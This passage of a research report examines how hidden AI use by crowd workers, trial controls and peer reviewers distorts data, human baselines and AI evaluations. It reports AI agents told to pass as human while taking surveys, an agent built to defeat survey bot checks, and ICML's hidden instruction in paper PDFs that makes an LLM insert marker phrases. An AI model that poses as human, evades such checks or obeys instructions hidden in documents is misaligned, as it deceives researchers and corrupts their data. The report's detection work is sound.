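An AUROC of 0.85 is also not enough to accuse anyone. If honest workers' and cheaters' scores follow bell curves of equal width, a cutoff that wrongly flags 5% of honest workers will catch about 43% of cheaters. If 100 of 1,000 workers cheat, this cutoff would flag about 43 cheaters and 45 honest workers.

### When the method fails

The requester has to guess which chatbot the cheaters use. Suppose they use a different one from the requester's guess, and it answers 1 on 80% of the questions where Z = 1. Two workers who copy it agree on every question, but their answers to different questions match only 68% of the time, so they score 0.32, higher than the honest pair's 0.22. Zhang and colleagues suggest getting answers from several LLMs, scoring each worker against each LLM, and keeping the lowest score. This worked when cheaters chose at random between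 two models and the requester had sampled both. If every cheater used a different model with different mistakes, older methods would catch them as outliers.

Workers who use AI for only some questions are also hard to find. In the example, someone who copies 30% of the time and is otherwise honest scores about 0.15. Over 180 questions, chance typically moves a score by about 0.05, so this worker is hard to tell from an honest one who scores 0.22. Over 20 questions, chance moves it by about 0.14, and even someone who copies every answer could pass.

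The researchers also constructed a case in which two workers who blend the chatbot's answers into their own honest views score higher than two honest workers. They consider it unrealistic because someone who has already thought about the question saves no time by cheating. That is a fair reply if the concern is laziness, but a conscientious annotator who asks a chatbot for a second opinion and sometimes defers to it does much the same thing, and she might score very well even though her labels would lean towards the chatbot's.

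### Watching people type and paste

A requester who controls the web page can record how a worker produced an answer. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin surveyed 250 people on Prolific and Mechanical Turk about drones and privacy for *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026). Their page recorded keystrokes, mouse clicks, timing, tab switches, and any text people copied or pasted.

Copying or pasting once was weak evidence of AI use, because about 31% of participants who were able to copy or paste did so at least once. The researchers flagged people who copied at least ten words of the survey and pasted at least ten words from elsewhere, or who pasted something for every open question. They also flagged anyone who pasted a telltale phrase from a chatbot's page or who admitted using AI. They never learned who had used AI, so they couldn't calculate the error rates of these checks.

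Other signals were weaker. Flagged people switched tabs more often, and a rule based on tab switches matched the researchers' flags 79.9% of the time. A rule that never flagged anyone would have matched 77% of the time, because only 46 of the 199 participants had a flag. Neither mouse clicks nor speed reliably distinguished flagged people from others. Flagged people took a median of about 10 minutes on the same pages that took others about 6, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. In Veselovsky and colleagues' summarising experiment, by contrast, workers who admitted using an LLM finished 22% faster. Speed is probably more informative when the task is long enough for AI to save time.

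Xu and Malkin also found a signal in answers to the question "If you could have dinner with anyone, who would it be?" Sixteen of the 46 flagged participants chose a scientist, often Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci, compared with one of the other 153. However, 41 of the 46 came from Mechanical Turk, while 145 of the other 153 came from Prolific. Differences between the groups, including in speed, may therefore reflect the platform as much as AI use.

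The copying and pasting rule would have missed the annotator in the wedding example, because she copied the two answers out of the page but only had to click to submit her choice. A rule for tasks answered with a click would have to look for copying alone, or for copying followed by a visit to another window and a quick choice. Such a rule could wrongly flag people who copy text to look up a word, and it would miss an annotator who gets the question to a chatbot without copying it.

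One remedy is to require annotators to explain their choices in writing. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a dataset of human judgements about how AI agents handle private information, did this for every choice. An LLM rated how specific the explanations were, and after checking by hand, the researchers removed annotators whose explanations were often poor. This was meant to catch low effort and might miss AI use, since a chatbot can easily write a specific explanation, but a written explanation at least gives a detector some text to examine. Annotators also saw an AI analysis of the case, but only after committing to their own judgement, which they could then revise. This gives annotators AI help openly and still keeps a record of what they thought without it.

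### Catching agents

An AI agent that does the whole task leaves different traces from a person who pastes in AI text. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) had nine agents each complete the same survey 40 times and compared them with 3,242 people on Prolific. Three were fully open, meaning anyone could download both the model and the software that controls the browser. Two ran a commercial model in open software, and four were commercial products.

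No single check reliably caught all nine agents, but three checks together caught them all in every run. reCAPTCHA caught two of the commercial agents, and a log of paste attempts caught the other two. Neither check worked well against the five agents that ran in open software, but one of several hidden instructions caught all five. This is encouraging, although nobody had tuned these agents to get past the checks, as a designer had done with the agent that defeated Zhang, Walatka and colleagues' survey tests. Checking for pastes would also flag many people.

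The agents differed from people far more in their writing than in their timing or ratings. The fully open agents came closest to people in timing but were the easiest to recognise from their text. Agents are therefore harder to detect in tasks that collect clicks but no text.

The fully open agents cost only electricity to run, once their owner had a suitable computer. The commercial models and products cost between 4 cents and $1.81 per survey. Rilla and colleagues conclude that researchers can no longer rely on running costs to keep agents out, though they did not test whether anyone could profit at scale.

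Some AI agents refuse to take surveys meant for humans, or disclose that they are AI. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin gave their drone survey to three commercial agents. Gemini's agent refused in all 90 attempts because the consent form called for real human responses. Claude's completed 17 of 30 attempts at the ordinary survey, but none of 30 when the survey asked people not to use AI. Perplexity's completed 7 of 30 attempts at that second version. Claude's and Perplexity's agents admitted to being AI in 61 of the 63 surveys they completed. Telling the agents to avoid detection made them refuse more often.

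Rilla and colleagues told their nine agents to identify as human, and only one regularly disclosed AI use. Asking "Did you use AI?" therefore catches careless owners of agents but few of those determined to hide AI use, though the question is very easy to include.

### Asking people not to use AI

In the earlier formula for when annotators benefit from using AI, obstacles reduce the time saved, monitoring raises the chance of getting caught, and penalties raise the loss if caught. Asking annotators not to use AI changes none of these and works only on those who care about the rules.

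Veselovsky and colleagues tested all nine combinations of three request conditions and three obstacle conditions on 720 Prolific workers who were summarising abstracts. Workers received no request, an indirect one ("in your own words") or a direct one not to use an LLM. They also faced no obstacle, a page with pasting disabled, or an abstract shown as an image so that they couldn't copy the text. AI use fell from 27.6% with no request or obstacle to 15.9% with a direct request and an image. The direct request and both obstacles reduced AI use significantly, but the indirect request had little or no effect.

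The obstacles seemed to work by reducing the time AI saved. When workers faced an obstacle, those who used AI were no longer significantly faster than those who didn't. An image is a weaker obstacle now that chatbots can read images, which they were only beginning to do when the researchers wrote up the experiment. Workers who knew that researchers were measuring ChatGPT use on these platforms were no less likely to use it.

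Both approaches had side effects. Workers who received the direct request kept fewer of the abstract's essential keywords, and the result was similar among summaries the detector judged human. The researchers suspect these workers avoided quoting the abstract in case quoting looked like AI use. Disabling paste removes one of the best signs of AI use, so part of any drop in detected use will come from weaker detection.

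Xu and Malkin's experiments are smaller and less conclusive. On Prolific, 4 of 50 participants were flagged before the researchers began asking people to agree not to use AI, and none were flagged afterwards, but the difference could easily be chance. On Mechanical Turk, they disabled copying and pasting for 51 people. About 29% gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policy, and 14% sent no keystroke data, perhaps because they had switched off the page's scripts. At least 27% may have used an LLM anyway. The researchers now advise leaving paste enabled and recording it. This is good advice for a platform with as many problems as Mechanical Turk. On Prolific, where Veselovsky and colleagues found that the obstacles worked, the better choice depends on whether the requester would rather prevent AI use or measure it.

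Requests can also draw attention to AI. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* warns that people who keep hearing about AI may start to suspect other participants, or write unnaturally to avoid sounding like a chatbot. Neither experiment measured these effects.

Paying for accuracy can also encourage effort, but it gets more expensive as AI improves. Suppose a worker values the effort of thinking about a question at 10 cents, and that effort raises accuracy from the chatbot's 75% to 95%. A bonus of 50 cents for each correct answer just covers the effort. If the chatbot's accuracy rises to 94% and the worker's stays at 95%, the bonus has to be $10. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves that accuracy-based pay stops motivating effort in this way. It proposes tying pay to audits instead, which can sustain some human effort at a limited cost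 however good AI gets.

### What researchers do

Researchers who collect written answers from crowd workers mostly rely on simpler methods than these. Of the 155 researchers whom Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed between August 2025 and March 2026, 100 had run such studies, and 44 of those had noticed AI use. (Nine of the 155 admitted using AI to fill in the survey about AI use.)

The 44 most often cited an AI-like writing style and unusually fast work, each named by 28 of them, and only five had used an AI-text detector. These choices are questionable because most people are poor at recognising AI text, speed was a poor guide in Xu and Malkin's survey, and the best detectors do well on text that an AI wrote in full. Velutharambath and colleagues consider detectors too unreliable to help, which is reasonable for answers that are short or lightly polished by AI but too pessimistic for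 long ones.

Nearly all of the 44 had expected AI use, and 31 had taken precautions. Twenty-one of them warned workers, 19 used attention checks, 10 disabled copying and pasting, and 6 used CAPTCHAs. Attention checks are a weak defence, since Westwood's agent passed almost all of them. Half of the 10 who expected AI use but took no precautions said they weren't sure what to do.

What they did next varied a lot:

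| Response to suspected AI use | Share of the 44 researchers |
|---|---|
| Excluded the data | 57% |
| Rejected the submission | 39% |
| Blocked the worker | 39% |
| Took no action against the worker | 30% |
| Kept the data with a label | 27% |
| Withheld payment | 16% |
| Kept the data with no special treatment | 14% |

Velutharambath and colleagues worry about researchers penalising workers on unreliable evidence of AI use. They advise anyone who excludes data to publish their exclusion rule and report the results with and without the excluded data.

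### False accusations and surveillance

A false positive rate that looks harmless for one study can be serious for a worker who takes part in hundreds. If a test wrongly flags one honest submission in 1,000, and its errors are independent, someone with 1,750 honest submissions has an 83% chance of at least one false flag. That is about the average number of submissions in Sehgal and colleagues' study.

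A few rejections can disqualify a worker from future jobs. Xu and Malkin, for instance, admitted only people whose approval rate was above 98%, so three rejections in 100 submissions would have excluded someone. The researchers paid everyone, whether or not they suspected AI use.

Workers may also have trouble defending themselves. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of complaints about AI on social media, quotes a labeller who believed an AI tool had mistaken eye movements for cheating. The labeller emailed to explain, but the company wouldn't reactivate the account. Nobody can check this story from the post alone. But someone accused of using a chatbot has no obvious way to prove they didn't, particularly if reviewers must keep their reasons secret, as the instructions for OpenAI's contractors require.

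Bans based on AI detectors are likely to do the most harm to workers with the least bargaining power. In *Data Work in Egypt* (2026), data workers describe platforms that use bans and surveillance to limit contact between workers. One said that people who complained together about a pay cut were banned, and another said that tasks paying $20 in Egypt pay $450 overseas. These complaints aren't about accusations of AI use, but a platform with this power over workers could also ban them solely because a detector flagged their work.

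Better evidence usually requires more surveillance. Xu and Malkin told people in advance that their page would record what they typed, where they clicked and their IP addresses. They suggest screen recording as a last resort. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution* lists webcams and supervised video calls among possible measures, but notes the privacy concerns. It also warns that honest people who repeatedly fail opaque checks may lose trust and put in less effort, which would damage the data the checks are meant to protect.

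Removing suspicious workers can also bias the data. The scoring method described earlier rewards people for agreeing with their peers in ways a chatbot doesn't predict. An honest annotator whose views differ from everyone else's would therefore score near zero, much like someone who copies a chatbot's answers. When Ghafouri and colleagues filtered a dataset about harmful content by removing the least consistent annotators, the average rating moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. That shift doesn't show whether the new average was closer to what people think.

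A sensible compromise is to require more evidence for penalising a worker than for excluding their data. A requester can pay for a suspicious submission and analyse the results with and without it. That costs a dollar or two on a survey, but could cost far more on expert work. Before withholding pay or banning someone, a requester should have more than one kind of evidence showing a pattern across many tasks, and should give the worker a chance to reply. Many occasional users would go unpunished. But in Sehgal and colleagues' study, a few heavy users made most of the AI-assisted submissions, and such frequent use leaves enough evidence to judge a worker fairly.

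## What breaks when models are measured against people

Researchers also rely on people to measure how capable an AI system is. They compare its test scores with a human baseline, and they run trials that compare people who have AI with a control group that doesn't. People also write the test questions, supply the correct answers and rate the system's output. If people in a baseline or control group secretly use AI, the results usually make AI look weaker or less useful than it is. AI-written questions and ratings can make a model look better than it is.

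AI researchers usually use the word "contamination" for a different problem, in which test questions leak into a model's training data and raise the model's score. Testers can get around a leak by writing new questions, but new questions don't help if people in the baseline group paste them into a chatbot. Pasting them in can even cause a leak, since the chatbot's developer may train on them.

The two problems can also offset each other, which makes both harder to notice. If a model would score 64% without a leak and people would score 60% without AI, a leak might raise the model's score to 70% while hidden AI use raises the people's to 66%. The four-point gap would still be correct, although both scores would be six points too high.

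### Human baselines

Imagine a test on which people score 60% unaided and 90% with AI. If 20% of the baseline group secretly use AI, the recorded baseline is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 90 = 66%. A model that scores 64% does better than unaided people, but the testers will report that it is below human level. In general,

recorded baseline = h + f × (a − h)

where h is the unaided score, a is the score with AI, and f is the share of people secretly using it. In this example, the baseline rises above the model's 64% once f exceeds about 13%. At the 1% rate that Sehgal and colleagues found on Prolific, the baseline would rise by only 0.3 points. At the rate of about a third found on summarising tasks, it would rise by 10. Hard test questions may be closer to the summarising tasks, since they too are laborious for people and quick for a chatbot. As with biased labels, recruiting more people won't fix the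 error.

The ranking will be wrong only if the people who cheat score higher than the model being tested. If they had copied that model's answers, they would have scored 64%, the baseline would have been 60.8%, and the model would still have ranked higher. Hidden AI use is therefore most likely to reverse the result for a small or old model, because participants can use a much better one. A leading model will usually still outscore people, but its lead will look too small.

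Reporting standards help only partly. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers without a human baseline to explain why and to justify what they use instead, such as expert judgement. But when developers who do have a baseline report that participants were allowed to use only a search engine, readers also need to know how the testers checked that participants followed this rule.

### When the baseline is a length of time

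METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures them by their time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, most of the human times come from professionals with an average of about five years' experience. METR pays them to do each task as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. Where it has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.

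Hidden AI use would make these tasks look shorter than they are. If AI makes people three times as fast, and they secretly use it in 30% of the timed attempts, the geometric mean of the completion times falls to 3^(−0.3), or 72%, of its true value. An eight-hour task would then be recorded as five and three-quarter hours. If this happened on every task, each model's time horizon would come out 28% too short. That is about two months of progress at the four-month doubling time that Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives for METR's original results.

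Some of the AI use behind these human times is disclosed. According to *WeirdML Time Horizons*, METR let people use LLMs when it timed them on one group of tasks, RE-Bench. Readers who know this can take it into account, but the resulting time horizon mixes aided and unaided human times.

The growth trend in METR's time horizons is more trustworthy than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to see how much errors in the human task times matter. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that shortens every task time by the same proportion also shortens every model's horizon by the same proportion, so it doesn't change the growth rate.

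Hidden AI use might be uneven across tasks, however. AI saves the most time on long tasks, which are also the hardest to supervise. If people used it mainly on those, the newest models' horizons would be understated the most, and progress would look slower than it was. ErnestScribbler raises a similar worry, that stronger professionals may have attempted the harder tasks, but couldn't test it with the available data.

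Timing people on long tasks is also expensive. Two attempts at each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would need 3,200 hours of skilled work. According to Newsroom America, METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds tasks with estimated human times far longer than those in the original set. Using estimates avoids the risk that timed participants cheat, but someone still has to guess how long the job would take without AI, and that gets harder as fewer professionals work without it.

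### Control groups

A randomised trial of AI assigns people by chance to work with or without it, so that any large difference between the groups should be due to AI. If some of the control group use AI anyway, the difference shrinks:

measured gain = true gain × (share of the AI group using AI − share of the control group using AI)

Suppose AI raises the success rate on a task from 40% to 60%, and everyone in the AI group uses it. If 30% of the controls secretly use it too, their success rate rises to 46%, and the measured gain is 14 points instead of 20. The required sample size grows roughly with the inverse square of the gain, so it about doubles. The last column shows how many people the trial needs for an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% significance level.

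| Controls secretly using AI | Control group's success rate | Measured gain | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 20 points | 95 |
| 10% | 42% | 18 points | 118 |
| 30% | 46% | 14 points | 196 |
| 50% | 50% | 10 points | 385 |

If researchers recruited 95 people per group on the assumption that no controls would use AI, but 30% did, they would have only about a 50% chance of detecting the gain from AI. They might well conclude that AI makes no difference.

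Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, estimated how many people in their control group cheated by using AI. In late 2025, 1,174 adults in Argentina replied online to an email from an imaginary boss about a business problem. Some had a chatbot built into the page, and the control group did not. The researchers told everyone not to leave the page, but 31% of the control group did. The researchers also took a snapshot of each answer every minute. In these snapshots, about 6% of the control group left direct evidence of AI use, such as emojis or pieces of a chatbot conversation. The text of another 7% grew in sudden jumps, like the text of people who had used the built-in chatbot. The total of about 13% doesn't include anyone who read an answer off a phone and typed it in.

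In the AI group, 84% of people used the chatbot, and about 13% of the control group used chatbots too, so AI use differed between the groups by 71 percentage points rather than 100. Cruces and colleagues point out that their estimates are therefore conservative compared with a control group that had no AI. The measured gain for people with less education was 1.24 standard deviations, a unit based on how much scores vary. Dividing that gain by the 70-point difference in AI use among these people gives about 1.8 for the effect of actually using AI. This correction assumes that the controls' chatbots helped as much as the official one, and that being in the AI group made no difference to people who didn't use AI. It also can't restore lost precision, because it enlarges the margin of error along with the estimate.

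Measuring models against people works only if researchers know roughly how many controls used AI, and monitoring doesn't stop everyone from using it. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), researchers asked people to stop using AI assistants and installed a browser extension that monitored for ChatGPT messages. Of the 263 people in the main group who finished the study, 19% broke the rule at least once, as did 8% of a comparison group who had to stop for only a day.

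AI use can also distort trials in which neither group is supposed to have it. Sehgal and colleagues cite a 2026 simulation by Asher and colleagues, who estimated that AI assistance in 10% of submissions would shrink an effect from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations. That matches what would happen if the assisted tenth didn't respond to the treatment at all, and a trial would need about 23% more people to make up for it. But in a second simulation they cite, by Westwood and Frederick, assistance at a rate of 4.4% inflated an effect by 2.3 percentage points. This could happen if, for instance, a chatbot reacted more strongly than people do to a persuasive message. At the 1% rate Sehgal and colleagues observed, Asher's effect would shrink only to about 0.396, so the distortion is probably still small in most ordinary online experiments.

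### Trials of dangerous skills

Contaminated controls matter most in safety trials that test whether AI helps novices do dangerous work, because they make the risk look smaller. If the earlier example were such a trial, AI would make success 1.5 times as likely, but the measured increase would be only 1.3 times. A developer that had promised extra safeguards at 1.5 times would therefore not apply them. In a productivity trial, the same mistake would only make a product look less useful.

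Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, took unusual care to keep their control group from using AI. For eight weeks in 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on tasks that model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet and leading LLMs, and the other half could use only the internet. The researchers supplied the laptops and phones. For the control group, they blocked all known AI tools on the devices and the network, including the AI summaries in search engines. They also blocked email and messaging so nobody could ask a friend.

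The researchers couldn't block AI use at home, although the rules forbade it there too. In an exit survey, 4 of the 76 controls admitted to using AI for the study, in no more than a quarter of sessions. Leaving them out changed none of the conclusions. The controls had some temptation to cheat, because between the second and eighth weeks they became more convinced that LLMs would have helped them.

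The trial found no significant benefit from AI. Only 5.2% of the LLM group and 6.6% of the controls completed the core tasks. Hidden AI use among the controls is unlikely to explain this, since even if all four in question had received the full benefit of AI, the measured gain would have shrunk by only about 5%. The low success rates were a bigger problem. Hong and colleagues had planned for rates of about 19% and 40%, and with so few successes they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When they pooled results across tasks, their best estimate was that LLMs made success 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore weak evidence that mid-2025 models were harmless, and even weaker evidence that today's models are.

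In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) got a very different result with biology problems solved on a computer. Novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The internet-only group had to avoid LLMs and use a search setting without AI summaries. The researchers logged all LLM use on their own platform, but acknowledge that participants could have used LLMs elsewhere. They argue this was unlikely on the written tasks, since most of those participants were staff working in person, for hourly pay that didn't depend on their scores.

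That is a fairly good argument, and if it is wrong, the true benefit was even larger. If we treat 4.16 as a simple ratio and suppose that 10% of the controls used AI as effectively as the LLM group, the true figure would be about 6.4. The objection therefore casts doubt on the exact figure but not on the finding that AI helped a lot. The control group did have another problem that would usually also make the benefit look smaller. A few participants found questions from two of the public tests online, so the researchers stopped collecting data on one test early and told people not to look at the answers to the other.

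These two trials differed in much more than how they kept control groups from using AI, so they can't show how much those measures mattered. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) takes the stricter view that researchers need to observe participants directly while they work, for both safety and data collection. Direct observation is practical in a laboratory, but much less so when participants plan an experiment at home over several weeks.

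### People who won't work without AI

Honest people can also spoil a control group by refusing to join it. In METR's first trial of AI coding tools, in early 2025, experienced software developers (16, according to Fortune) submitted tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a margin of error from 2% to 39% longer.

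METR began a larger trial that August, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who returned from the first trial, and 4% less for the newcomers, but both margins of error included zero. METR (2026) no longer trusts the design, mainly because more developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50% said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI condition. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people more selective.

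For example, a developer might have ten tasks of equal length. AI would save 10% of the time on seven of them and 60% on the other three, for an average of 25%. If the developer submits only the first seven, the trial measures a saving of 10%, even though everyone has followed the rules. METR concludes that its estimates are probably too low, and that developers were likely getting more help from AI in early 2026 than a year before. It calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

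Studies can drop the no-AI group and compare people using different models. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make the same program run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, which makes them about 1.8 times as fast. Recruiting should be easier with this design because nobody has to give up AI, but it doesn't measure how much either model adds to unaided work.

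### Questions, reference answers and votes

A benchmark can favour a particular model if that model was used to write part of the test. Suppose a contractor secretly uses chatbot X to write 20 of a benchmark's 100 questions, along with their reference answers. On the 80 questions written by people, X scores 60% and its rival Y scores 64%. On the other 20, X scores 95% because it tends to agree with its own answers, while Y scores 70%. Overall, X scores 67% and Y about 65%, so the weaker model ranks first.

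Wrong reference answers also lower the scores of models that answer correctly. If a chatbot supplied all the reference answers and got 10% of them wrong, a perfect model would score 90%. A weaker model that shares the chatbot's mistakes could score higher, and LLMs share many mistakes. This matters most near the top of a benchmark, where a few wrong reference answers can decide which model leads.

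Preference leaderboards rank models by the votes of visitors, who compare two anonymous answers and pick the better one. If people are evenly split between models A and B, but 10% of the votes come from a bot that always picks A, A gets 55% of the votes. Leaderboards often use a chess-style rating scale, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. On that scale, the bot's votes give A a false lead of about 35 points.

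We know much less about how often this happens than about how it would work. The leaked Scale AI documents show that people hired as experts have submitted AI text as their own, but the documents concern training data rather than benchmarks or leaderboards. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) proposes that regulators who rely on benchmarks should require developers to disclose where the questions came from, as well as the credentials and pay of whoever designed the hardest ones. Disclosing pay would help because a contractor who earns a flat fee per difficult question has an obvious reason to let a chatbot write it, and credentials alone wouldn't reveal that incentive.

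Openly using AI to mark answers is much less of a problem, because researchers can check it. Cruces and colleagues had GPT-5-mini mark every answer ten times and averaged the scores. Two economics students then marked a random 10% of the answers without AI, and their scores closely matched the model's. The match would have meant very little if the students had secretly used a chatbot.

The same applies to tests of whether a model's judgement is as good as a person's. In METR's November update, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. If the reference scores in such a test secretly came from AI, the models would seem to have better judgement than they do.

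### Should people have AI in the comparison?

Some researchers would argue that unaided people are the wrong comparison. Most programmers and many scientists now work with AI, so a score from people working without it describes an increasingly rare situation. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, a 2026 review, asks when AI use should count as normal human behaviour rather than contamination. It answers that researchers must first specify whether they are studying a person or a person with AI.

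The right comparison depends on the decision. An employer choosing between a new model and the one its staff already use should compare people using each. An employer deciding whether staff should check a model's work needs to compare the model alone with the model and a person together. The model alone may do better, since Zhang, Knight and colleagues found that LLMs working alone often beat novices who were using them. To find out whether AI lets novices do something dangerous that they otherwise couldn't, researchers need to compare novices who have AI with novices who don't.

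Studies that compare people with and without AI need to define "without AI." *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) gave its control group Google with the AI features switched off. The researchers accepted that students don't normally search this way, but they wanted a clear difference between searching and using a chatbot. That seems right for studying what chatbots do to learning, but it would be the wrong control for predicting what happens when a school blocks ChatGPT and still allows Google.

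*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that many capability thresholds in safety rules refer to increasing human capabilities or automating expert-level work without specifying whether the people in the comparison can use AI. A developer could then pass or fail the same threshold depending on which comparison group it chose.

Comparing each new model only with people using the previous one can also hide a large risk. Suppose novices succeed at a dangerous task 20% of the time without AI, and each of five successive models adds 8 percentage points. If a rule requires safeguards when a model adds more than 10 points, none of the five will trigger it, yet novices will succeed 60% of the time with the fifth. Only a comparison with unaided people, or with a fixed older model, would show the total increase.

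*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends that developers report scores for people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. Reporting all three costs more, but it lets readers choose the comparison they need, as long as the people in the first group actually worked without AI.

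## When reviewers hand their judgement to AI

Organisations often have both an AI and a person check important work, because each should catch flaws that the other misses. If the person secretly gets the answer from an AI, the work may receive only one real check, even though the record shows two approvals.

### How two checks become one

Suppose an AI check and a human check each miss 20% of flaws. If their misses are independent, 4% of flaws get past both. But if the human reviewer gives half the cases to the same AI and copies its verdict, the second check repeats the first in those cases, and 20% of their flaws get past both. The figure for the other half is still 4%, so the average is 12%.

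| Share of cases the reviewer passes to the same AI | Flaws the reviewer misses | Flaws both checks miss | Share of the AI's misses that the reviewer catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 4% | 80% |
| Half | 20% | 12% | 40% |
| All | 20% | 20% | 0% |

The reviewer misses 20% of flaws in every row, so a manager who measured only her accuracy would find nothing wrong. The manager could detect the copying only by counting how many flaws the reviewer catches that the AI missed.

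Using a different AI helps less than one might hope, because the two models can make the same mistakes. If they shared mistakes as often as the three leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested on another task, about 13% of flaws would still get past both checks when a reviewer passed every case to the second model. Honest reviewers won't cut that share to 4% either if some flaws are hard for both people and AI to spot.

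### AI-written peer reviews

Scientific peer review is the best-measured case of this problem. At a machine learning conference, several researchers separately score and comment on each paper before the organisers decide whether to accept it. Some conferences publish these reviews, which are long enough for AI-text detectors to work fairly well.

Reviewers began using AI soon after ChatGPT was released. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024) estimated that AI had substantially rewritten between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text of reviews for several AI conferences, depending on the conference, but found no sign of this in reviews for the *Nature* family of journals. *The AI Review Lottery* (2024) examined 28,028 reviews for the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) and estimated, using the detector GPTZero, that at least 15.8% were written with AI help. When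 an AI-assisted review and a human one gave the same paper different scores, the AI-assisted score was higher 53.4% of the time. According to *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025), the average difference was about 0.14 points.

By the 2026 conference, AI was writing many reviews outright. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reported that the detector company Pangram labelled 15,899 reviews as fully AI-written and found some AI involvement in more than half of all reviews. Pangram has an interest in a high number, but false positives can't explain much of it. When the company ran the same software on reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT, it labelled none as fully AI-written.

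It is less clear how many of those reviewers let AI judge the paper. ICLR requires reviewers to disclose any use of an LLM and holds them responsible for its output. Mixed text is a problem here too. Five detectors evaluated on 50,156 reviews often labelled human reviews as AI-written after an LLM had polished them.

Reviews with more AI involvement gave higher scores. Emi argues that this shows reviewers delegating their judgement, because polishing the wording shouldn't change a score. This is suggestive, but the scores may also be higher because lenient or hurried reviewers are more likely to use AI. *The AI Review Lottery* compared reviews of the same paper, which controls for differences between papers but not between reviewers.

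### A randomised trial

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) dealt with both problems in 2026 by assigning rules about AI at random. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. A strict rule banned any use of LLMs in reviewing. A looser rule let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to assess the paper or draft the review. Of the 16,877 papers whose authors had accepted the looser rule, the organisers randomly moved 1,686 to the strict one.

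The choice of rule made almost no difference to papers' scores or acceptance rates. Papers under the strict rule scored 3.31 out of 6 on average and 27.0% were accepted, compared with 3.32 and 26.5% for the rest. Reviews under the looser rule were about 7% longer, and the senior researchers who oversaw the process rated them very slightly better.

The trial is good evidence about the rules but weaker evidence about AI, because many reviewers used AI under either rule. In a sample of reviews, Pangram labelled 59% as human-written for papers moved to the strict rule and 37% for papers under the looser rule, so the rule changed AI use in only about 22 of every 100 reviews. If AI use raised a score by 0.14 points, as it seemed to at ICLR, the two groups' average scores would differ by only 0.03 points, which is within the trial's margin of error. This comparison is rough because the conferences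 use different scoring scales. The trial makes a large effect of AI use on scores unlikely but is compatible with the small one found earlier.

Average scores also can't show whether reviewers still catch different flaws. In the two-check example, the reviewer's accuracy stays the same while the value of her check falls to zero. Kim, Deng and colleagues recommend that future studies measure the accuracy of reviews. That would help, but researchers would also have to check whether reviewers of the same paper miss the same flaws.

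*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026), an observational study, found that AI-aided reviews matched the final decisions less well than human reviews did, even for borderline papers, where a review matters most. This is only weak evidence that the AI-aided reviews were worse, because final decisions are often wrong too.

### How many reviewers broke the rules

ICML also tried to catch reviewers who broke the strict rule. In each PDF, the organisers put an instruction, hidden from human readers, that told any LLM reading the file to include two particular phrases in its review (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*). They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of a reviewer being assigned any given pair was less than one in ten billion. The chance of wrongly flagging even one review across the conference was about 1 in 10,000, and a person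 checked every flag.

The method caught 795 reviews by 506 people, all of whom had agreed not to use an LLM. Of these reviewers, 398 had to review because they had submitted papers, and ICML rejected 497 of their submissions.

Those 795 reviews are about 1.5% of the reviews under the strict rule, but other measures of AI use are much higher. In an anonymous survey after the conference, 22.5% of reviewers under the strict rule admitted using an LLM. Pangram labelled nearly half of a sample of reviews of strict-rule papers as at least partly AI-written. The hidden phrases catch only people who upload the PDF and paste the output with little editing, and most of the reviewing period came after the trick became public. Pangram's figure may include people who used a grammar checker without realising it relied on an LLM, which the rule allowed. The survey probably underestimates AI use, since it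 was voluntary and left out everyone the conference had caught.

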